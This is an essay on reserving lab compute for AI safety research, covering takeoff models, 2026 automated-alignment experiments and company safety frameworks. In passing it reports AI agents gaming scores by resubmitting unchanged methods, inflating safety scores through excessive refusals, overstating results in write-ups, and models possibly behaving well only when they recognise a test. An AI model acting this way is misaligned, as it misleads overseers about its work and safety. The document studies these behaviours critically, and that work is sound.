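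Whether customers lose less when the reserve comes from capability research therefore depends on how much of that compute they could use. If they could use all of it, they would have 95 percent of the lab's compute after takeoff and would lose a great deal with each month of delay, so they would do better to give up some compute during takeoff. If they could use no more than their usual 45 percent, they would lose little from delay, and capability research should give up compute as well. Customers lose the same amount from either source when they can use 63.5 percent.

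Fairly small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer on whether the reserve's compute should come from capability research or from customers. If a lab uses more than 64 percent of its compute for capability research, losing a percentage point slows progress so little that the reserve should come from capability research, regardless of what customers could use later. Below 42 percent, it should always come from customers. Larsen and Dean's illustrative lab is right at 64 percent, and Anthropic's true share may be higher. The answer also changes with how strongly research speed depends on compute. If halving the compute for capability research slowed it by less than about a fifth, the reserve should come from capability research; if it slowed it by more than about 45 percent, the reserve should come from customers.

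The value placed on customer services matters just as much. Replacing the square root with a fourth root makes the harm to customers rise more steeply with each further loss of service, and the reserve should then come out of capability research in every case. Gan acknowledges that this is a choice about how to value services, not an estimate. The model also measures services with an index instead of revenue, so it can't show how a reserve would affect the lab's own finances.

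The source of compute for a small reserve hardly matters at Gan's standard lab. When the limit on lost services is 11.5 percent, allowing cuts to capability research improves the best plan by less than a point. When the limit is 69 percent, it improves the plan by 9 to 16 points. A lab or regulator could therefore start a modest reserve with whichever compute is easier to get, but a large one should come partly out of capability research. The exception is a lab that already puts most of its compute into capability research. If that share is 65 percent, cutting it can gain 8.5 points even with a small reserve.

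### Committing before anyone knows what works

A lab that promises a reserve in advance has to choose its size without knowing how well safety research will work. Gan tests how much this uncertainty matters by comparing 13 versions of the model. In some, safety research is only a quarter or half as productive as assumed. In others, knowledge gained on weak models is less useful for strong ones, or the danger continues after takeoff. The regulator considers only constant shares that stay within both limits in every version, and picks the ones that do least badly in the worst case.

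In the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capability, the fixed shares come within 0.3 points of the best constant shares a fully informed regulator could have picked. In these versions, the effectiveness of safety research does not change how much a given share costs customers or how much delay it causes. The regulator can therefore choose from the same shares in each version, and roughly the same ones are best.

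This supports early commitment, although the outcome can still be bad. When safety research is a quarter as productive, the chance of catastrophe is 97.9 percent at full speed and 96.8 percent with the fixed shares. The regulator still has little to regret, because no other constant shares within the limits would have done much better.

A regulator's ignorance leads to larger losses, up to 5.9 points, in the versions where safety work also advances capability. Each unit of safety compute there speeds up capability progress as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. Better models then reach customers sooner and make up for some of the services they lost. A regulator who had known this could have set a larger safety share.

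The AI Futures Project would do the opposite and keep its safety floor low until safety work produced little capability progress. It counts faster progress as lost time, whereas Gan counts it as a benefit to customers. Both would need to know how much capability progress safety work produces, so auditors would have to measure this before anyone raised a reserve much above its starting level.

The test has two gaps that matter for a real promise. It assumes that the lab obeys, because the lab in this model has no aims of its own. Gan covers races between labs elsewhere. The test also leaves out the possibility that safety research achieves almost nothing.

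### When slowing down makes things worse

If safety research produces no knowledge, slowing capability research raises the risk, because the lab passes through the same dangerous capability levels but spends longer at each. Under that assumption, the rule in Gan's companion paper that resembles the AI Futures Project's floors raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80 percent. A rule that makes capability researchers use older models raises it by 16.8 points, because it adds most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

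Taking compute only from customers avoids this problem. If the research fails, customers lose services for no benefit, but every model still arrives on its original date and the danger is unchanged. This is a good reason to start a reserve with customer compute while there is little evidence that the research works.

A pause can lower the risk even without any safety research. Compute keeps growing while the lab waits, so when it resumes, it passes through the later and more dangerous levels faster. This effect means that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points. The benefit depends on the assumption that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. Many people who favour slowing down believe that a rushed lab makes more mistakes. If they are right, slowing capability research could be worthwhile even when safety research achieves little, and a rush after a pause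 could cancel the benefit of waiting.

### Early or late in takeoff

The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in takeoff, while Gan's best plans shift compute away from safety research as takeoff proceeds.

They disagree largely because, in Gan's standard case, better models speed up capability research tenfold but do not speed up safety research at all. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* calculates that better models would have to make safety research more than 3.2 times as productive over the takeoff before its share of compute should ever rise relative to customers' share. Even that might not be enough, because the productivity gain must also outpace the decline in the danger left to prevent.

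The standard case also favours early spending because it assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. The lab therefore learns no more from 5 percent of a fleet eight times as large than from 5 percent of the original one. If learning grew with the number of chips, part of the argument for spending early would no longer hold.

Gan tests timing more directly in the companion paper. In the model, the lab stops capability research for 12 months, gives the freed compute to safety research, and then continues as before. Gan varies how much better safety research becomes by the end of takeoff and how much of the early knowledge is still useful by then.

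| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if it starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

By Gan's numbers, tripling the productivity of safety research does not justify waiting if early findings remain useful. Waiting helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early findings also go out of date. The AI Futures Project argues that smarter models will help with safety research, which would meet only the first condition. Early findings would probably lose some value if certain dangerous behaviours appear only in more capable models. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which row of the table is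 closest to reality.

The case for an early trigger is still fairly strong, because starting too early does less harm than starting too late. In the row most favourable to waiting, a lab that pauses at once ends up only 3 points worse off than one that picks the ideal month. In Gan's standard case, a pause that begins after about month 17 makes things worse, because the lab holds a dangerous model when there is little danger left to prevent. A late trigger would also require precise testing. The lab covers the second half of the capability range in three months, so if testing detected the threshold two months late, the pause would miss most of that half.

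These findings support a trigger around Automated Coder, where the AI Futures Project also puts its trigger. Takeoff in Gan's model begins at that milestone, so the model can't be used to test whether an earlier start would be better. The case for reducing the reserve halfway through, as in the twelve-stage plan, is much weaker. It depends on early knowledge continuing to protect later models, and if that fails, the lab will have given up its safety compute just as it enters the most dangerous months. Keeping the reserve in place from Automated Coder until the end of takeoff would be worse for customers, but it would work reasonably well whether or not early knowledge continues to protect later models.

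### How much would be worth spending

Gan sets the limit on lost services without asking what a lower risk is worth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, takes up that question for society as a whole in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones compares the consumption people give up today with the value of the lives that spending might save. A rough version of the calculation multiplies three numbers to get the ratio of safety spending to consumption:

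0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The first number means spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. The second is the chance of extinction. The third is the value of an average American's remaining life, about $10 million, measured in years of consumption.

The full model supports much higher spending. Its standard case assumes a 1 percent risk over about ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs, without counting the welfare of future generations.

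One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, almost 20 times what OpenAI spent on all its compute in 2025. Labs' reserves could not cover spending on that scale, and Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Gan's 11.5 percent limit is far smaller, amounting to less than 0.4 percent of the services one lab's customers would receive over five years.

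Jones starts from a far lower risk than Gan but still finds a case for spending far more, because the calculation places a high value on saving lives. In a third of Jones's simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Jones had to guess how much each dollar would reduce the risk, and Gan had to guess how much a month of research would achieve.

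## Experiments on whether more compute produces more safety

Gan's model assumes that doubling safety's share of compute speeds up learning by about a fifth. The closest experiments, all from 2026, give AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) a research problem and a budget, and most compare the results with human work. None tests the assumption directly by giving one safety team twice the compute of another. Extra compute helped a great deal on some problems and very little on others.

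### Failures that have a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known failures to fix in small open models. One was deception, in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. Others included sycophancy, or caving to a user's mistaken belief, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Each failure already had benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score).

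Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then tried again, and it could see what the other agents had found. The score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed on each benchmark. These results were averaged so that a method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

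The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For almost every failure, the methods also worked in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote proposals for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. The agents had an advantage because they could test about 150 methods per failure and keep the best, while the humans could not see results or revise their proposals.

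Still, compute made it possible to test so many methods, and at low cost. Running an agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents could work for the full 48 hours for less than $1,000, not counting the training chips. A single human proposal could cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour the researchers received. The agents reached similar scores in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not.

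Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also found that agents outperformed human researchers on the scored problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents had closed 97 percent of the gap to a model trained on correct answers. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000.

### How quickly the returns fall

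Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on each of two larger models, with eight H100 chips per agent, to reduce ten failures at once. A score of 20 means roughly that the agents reduced every failure by a fifth of the possible amount. The agents reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of a run.

| Model | First 2 hours | End of day 1 | Day 3 | End of the week |
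|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 11.2 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2 | 20.2 | 38.7 | 38.7 |

On the larger model, the agents submitted 227 versions that received a score, and the last 112 improved nothing.

The agents achieved higher scores only by making the models refuse more. One version of the smaller model scored 48, more than twice the winner's score, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests too often. Refusals accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on that model. Without the check for excessive refusals, more compute would have produced models that looked safer partly because they were less helpful.

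Among the top-scoring methods, a higher score was also a weaker sign of real improvement. On deception, a mid-ranked method did as well as the winner in simulated conversations. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the mid-ranked method improved results by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. Chen and colleagues compared only four methods for each of these two failures, so they cannot tell whether improvement stops or only slows.

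The results depended heavily on how many benchmarks the agents worked on. Agents that worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 71 percent of the gap on it, but only 2 percent on a second benchmark, and they made the model worse on a third. Extra attempts also did not make up for a poor type of method. In one sycophancy run, agents could use only plain imitation training, but with any data they could construct. They tried more methods than agents in any other version of the run and closed 4.5 percent of the gap, compared with 26.4 percent when agents could use any method.

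All these results describe returns on one problem or a fixed set of problems. A lab with more compute could work on other failures instead of raising the same score, so its total returns might not fall much as long as it had sound benchmarks for those failures. Such benchmarks require human work. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses.

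The experiments were also tiny by a frontier lab's standards. Each week-long run had about 16,000 chip-hours for training, worth roughly $100,000 at Amazon's October price. A 5 percent safety floor on OpenAI's 2025 compute spending would have paid for about 8,000 such runs in a year. Results at the scale of one run are weak evidence of how much an additional run would add to a budget that large.

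### Choosing experiments and finding new ideas

A lab can get more from the same chips by choosing its experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them with at most 40 hours of H100 time. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by a human expert. There were 24 experts in total, and at least two attempted each task.

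Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, could reach the same score as the experts with about 43 percent of the compute, making it 2.3 times as efficient. Because there were only eight tasks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 87 percent. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have kept doubling at their earlier rate of about once every 15 months.

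If this skill carries over to safety research, a fixed-size reserve will achieve more as models improve. Gan's standard case, in which better models speed up capability research but not safety research, would then be too pessimistic about problems of this kind. But the tasks represent frontier AI research in general, so a lab's capability teams would get the same benefit from their much larger share of compute.

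Agents given a score to aim for may still lack the ideas to reach it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

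Chen and colleagues' agents may have succeeded because they did not need a new idea. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods built on the same approach from a 2023 paper. Compute seems to help most when the literature already contains a method that works and there is a score for choosing the best version of it.

### Work that someone has to judge

Much safety research has no score. Examples include forecasting the risks of future systems and deciding whether a model is being deceptive, which depends on what the model believes and intends. For this work, a lab has to rely on judgement, starting with the choice of which projects to run.

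*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

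Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the estimate for human researchers is 77 percent. Each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points, so even the best one may be little better than guessing. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. In Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), two other newer models also scored near chance. General progress in AI has evidently not improved scores on this test much.

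Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people. Fable 5 already reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions.

People also find this hard. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. Discussing the proposals and keeping only confident ratings raised agreement to 68 percent. The test also measures agreement with researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked.

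AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a separate experiment in which agents carried out whole research projects. The agents received the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and had six days to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

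The agents stopped after spending $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets. They had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and when their own reviews found serious flaws, they mostly added caveats. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. Even so, a larger budget would hardly have helped, because the agents left more than half of their money unspent.

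*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study, points to a similar weakness. It compares over 90,000 proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in four areas of AI published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers went on to pursue. This standard is imperfect because a good idea that no one else had would count against an agent.

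Spending more compute on work that nobody can judge well might even be harmful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. The lab would then believe it had aligned its next model when it had not. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test are a mild example of how such a failure could begin.

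### Models far more capable than these

None of these experiments can show whether the same methods would work on a deceptive model much more capable than its testers. The two larger models in the week-long runs showed almost no sign of recognizing that they were being tested, but OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time. A model like Astra might score better after training only because it had learned to behave well during tests.

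In their test closest to frontier conditions, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the checkpoint's score on a safety audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is impressive for 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only the ten chosen failures, and the two models were nearly equal in ability. They also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks.

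More capable agents might also be less honest researchers. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the count leaves out any cheating the monitor missed.

Experiments on more capable models may be slower as well. Some failures might appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so each test would take days instead of minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Researchers would have no benchmark for failures that no one has seen yet.

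### A reserve made only of compute

A lab that received only compute could use it well on failures that have reliable benchmarks. It would also be tempted to work only on those failures, because that work produces publishable results quickly and would easily count toward a safety floor like the AI Futures Project's. The lab could then meet the floor while making little progress on the problems that are hardest to judge.

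Those problems need people who can choose between proposals, notice when a line of research has failed and check the results. Wen and colleagues say that alignment already has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Automating the scored problems would free some of those researchers for the other problems, but the automated research would also produce more ideas and papers for them to assess. A reserve ought therefore to include staff time.

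A compute reserve should also cover the cost of running the best available agents. In a survey reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. When a separate question asked about headcount instead, the median answer was 40 percent. The trades were hypothetical and the survey was not limited to safety researchers, but the results suggest that compute is worth much less to a team without good agents.

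The evidence is another reason to start with a small safety floor and raise it later. At first, the lab would have few good benchmarks and few people to judge the work that benchmarks don't cover, so a floor of 25 percent could produce more work than the lab could evaluate. The lab could use part of the early compute to make more benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest having AI turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, although someone would still need to check that the test measures the right thing.

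## What company frameworks and laws provide at their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have all committed to adding safeguards at capability thresholds, but none of their frameworks reserves a share of compute for safety research at those thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal duty to fund safety work because it explicitly mentions computing resources, but it specifies no amount.

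A duty to add safeguards can still shift resources to safety work. If a lab may not release a model until its safeguards work, every week of delay costs it revenue, so managers have good reason to give the safeguards team what it asks for. Anthropic describes its policy as a "forcing function" of this kind. It credits the policy with bringing departments together to build its ASL-3 protections, which are the classifiers, access controls and security measures around models that could help someone make a biological weapon. But the pressure lasts only while the lab is willing to hold the model back. It also favours work needed for the next release over research that might take longer to produce results.

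### The nearest provisions on resources

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish risk thresholds and the measures they would take on reaching them, and to assign "sufficient resources" to keep those promises. Each company decides for itself what is sufficient, and no regulator enforces the commitments.

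Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company carries out the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". This duty applies whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models, which gives the job some leverage. But the officer shares the final decision on risk with the chief executive, and the policy sets no budget for the officer to allocate.

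Only one phrase in Anthropic's policy ties resources to a threshold. When its models can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, Anthropic plans to "resource and complete" ambitious security projects meant to keep out the world's best-equipped attackers. A security team could cite this phrase in an argument over budgets, but it includes no figure and doesn't cover alignment work.

The original 2023 version of Anthropic's policy called for using 1 percent of compute on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do during a test. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort a likely adversary would make, because it had found that specific methods go out of date as research advances. This reasonable objection to fixing a testing method in advance applies less to fixing a budget, since a team can spend the same share of compute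 on whichever methods are current.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards "during development, irrespective of deployment plans". A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards the company needs. The framework does not reserve compute or staff for either level.

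In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It has a section on who is responsible for managing risk. Knowing who is responsible helps a safety team only if that person can also get the team chips and staff.

A threshold affected how OpenAI worked in August 2026. The company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it was also alarmed by a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes added urgency in OpenAI's work on monitoring, alignment and containment. Safety staff may well have gained resources when the company suspended its largest training run that year, but the framework gave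 them no prior claim to those resources.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The company runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one, and staff then draw up a response plan. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable degree. The framework also recommends a security standard for the model's weights at each level. A response plan could include more researchers or more compute, but the framework does not require either.

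The other four companies' frameworks of 2025 follow the same pattern:

- Meta would stop developing a model that reached its critical level of risk in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons, until it had reduced the risk.
- xAI sets numerical limits for its models' behaviour, such as how often they answer restricted questions about weapons, and says it intends to name an owner for each risk.
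- Microsoft would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce.
- Amazon would not deploy a model that crossed one of its thresholds without suitable safeguards.

A pause at Microsoft or Meta would free compute, as any pause does, but neither company says that safety research would receive it.

### How the frameworks define automated AI research

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

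Anthropic sets three conditions for that acceleration. First, it must observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, meaning both the rate it would have predicted and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, caused much of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

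Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, a lab uses 3 times as much compute and gets 3 times as much out of each unit of it:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold
year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

This test is harder to meet than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. Anthropic narrowed the definition further in July 2026. The threshold would not be met if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and kept overall progress steady, however much the tools contributed. The company admits that the start of runaway self-improvement has been hard to define.

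OpenAI sets a higher threshold than Anthropic, at a fivefold acceleration of AI development rather than a twofold one. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough to continue. The framework's lower level, High, requires stronger security once a model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would.

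A fivefold acceleration sustained for months would be a poor trigger for a reserve, because the lab in Gan's model covers the second half of the capability range in only three months. The test for a superhuman research scientist could give earlier warning, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has given no criterion for recognising one. The essay also criticises OpenAI for deciding by itself whether a model has crossed this threshold. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks and for deliberate underperformance, but nobody outside the company tested it for self-improvement.

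Google DeepMind has one level for models that substantially accelerate AI progress and another for models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at a comparable cost. Reaching either level mainly leads to better protection of the model's weights, with a higher standard for full automation. The company would also want a safety case before using such a model widely in-house. Covering internal use matters because a lab could do all of its automated research without releasing anything.

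Amazon has a threshold for AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Microsoft tracks "advanced autonomy", which is broader. Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks had no threshold for automated research, so both companies would have to adopt one before it could trigger a reserve.

### Anthropic's declaration in November 2026

Anthropic has declared its threshold for automated research met, nine months after saying it was not. The evidence was weak for most of that time.

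In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the equivalent threshold in its older policy. It added that the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out confidently, and that the assessment relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had already become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

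Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July, finding it far from able to replace research staff. Webull reports that by August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The risk report containing this assessment also raised the estimated risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic did not plan to release its strongest internal model, but it was not slowing development broadly.

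In the autumn, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it might soon meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had not found that any current model exceeded it. On November 9, Anthropic published a safety assessment that put its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold but called that judgement uncertain. The next day, it announced in a further amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true. The safety assessment covers a single model, while the amendment describes where Anthropic expects its research to go.

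The blogger thezvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that current models have met the threshold too. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, though with help from a newer internal model than Mythos 5.2. The post also cites an estimate that progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.88, with a plausible range of 1.62 to 2.28. As thezvi says, these figures cannot rule out a factor of 2 or more, but they cannot confirm it either. If a safety team's compute depended on whether the factor had reached 2, the team could spend months arguing about it.

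Anthropic could make the declaration when it did because its policy covers expected as well as observed progress. A reserve would benefit from the same wording, since a forecast would give safety teams some time to prepare. However, this wording leaves even more to the judgement of the company's leaders.

The declaration did not entitle safety research to any resources. Under the policy, Anthropic's plan at this threshold includes the security projects, thorough logging and AI monitoring of its own development work, systematic alignment tests of its models, better internal attempts to break its safeguards, and outside review of what it reports. These all take staff and compute, but the company can do them well or barely at all without breaking a numerical promise. Anthropic moved staff to safety teams and delayed its next training run in the same season, but the policy required neither.

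Some duties depend on a model being "highly capable", meaning that Anthropic has concluded it crosses this threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the full text and publish an assessment. Because the company based its declaration on future models, it is unclear whether any existing model counts. UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering policy changes to preserve human control over how it develops frontier models.

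### Goals that Anthropic can change

Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3 of the policy in February, moving much of the detail into two new kinds of document. One is the risk report, which the company first published that month and publishes every three to six months. Each report must cover the threats, the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It does not have to state how much compute or how many staff safety work received.

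The other is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic explains in the policy that it wants public goals because this work would otherwise be hard to "prioritize and resource". The work may need sacrifices from several parts of the company and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Supporters of a reserve see the same problem, but Anthropic relies on the embarrassment of missing public goals instead of reserving a fixed amount of resources. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on the company but that Anthropic does not treat them as hard commitments.

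The Roadmap's record so far is mixed. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed part of its security research from May 15 to September 30 to free people and equipment for a broader effort to fix weak points in its security. It expected that effort to do more for safety, and had come to doubt that working on isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. The resources stayed within security, so safety work lost nothing overall. By October, Anthropic judged that it had broadly achieved the postponed goal, although it had put off the matching physical security controls "in favor of other work".

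Anthropic met another goal almost three months early. It wanted an internal method that would find ways around its biological weapons safeguards better than the outsiders who earn bug bounties for doing so. Its automated system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. As in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, automation helped most where success was easy to score.

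The alignment goal is the most relevant to a reserve. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic aimed to check a sample of its training data by October 1 against Claude's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. It also aimed to assess its models' alignment with the help of interpretability research, and to test those assessments thoroughly on models it had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic did most of this, but it tested the assessments less extensively than intended, and it stopped the routine checks of training data because they found nothing that other reviews had missed.

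On October 19 Anthropic retired the goal while it considers which goals work best for alignment. Three weeks later, it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The October Roadmap has dated goals for security, safeguards, internal monitoring and policy, but none for alignment. Anthropic still assesses alignment as part of its policy, and dropping a check that finds nothing may be sensible. But retiring a goal also ends any claim on resources that went with it. If the alignment team had held a reserve of compute instead, it could have abandoned one line of research and kept the compute for the next.

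### Measures that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's main promise, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. The promise applied whether or not competitors did the same.

Anthropic gave up that promise because the total risk depends on every developer. If one lab paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the paused lab would lose its ability to do safety research on frontier models. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3 therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, it recommends security strong enough to resist even hostile states and a strong argument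 that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these standards alone.

It does make some promises that depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The promise ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.
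- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
- If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These cases do not cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it might still pause then, but it has not promised to. It has promised that if it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals are creating anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report.

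Critics think Anthropic gave up too much. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. After reading the company's share prospectus, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A company in that position has strong reasons to interpret a flexible policy in its own favour. Anthropic has since announced the 14-day wait before using new models for capability research, so it is willing to accept at least a small restriction on its own.

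Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing against an unlimited promise to stop, but much less so against reserving resources for safety work. A lab that moved 5 percent of its compute to safety research would lose a little speed but stay at the frontier, where it could still study the newest models and influence the industry. Anthropic could have replaced its promise to stop with a minimum share of compute for safety without giving careless rivals much of an advantage.

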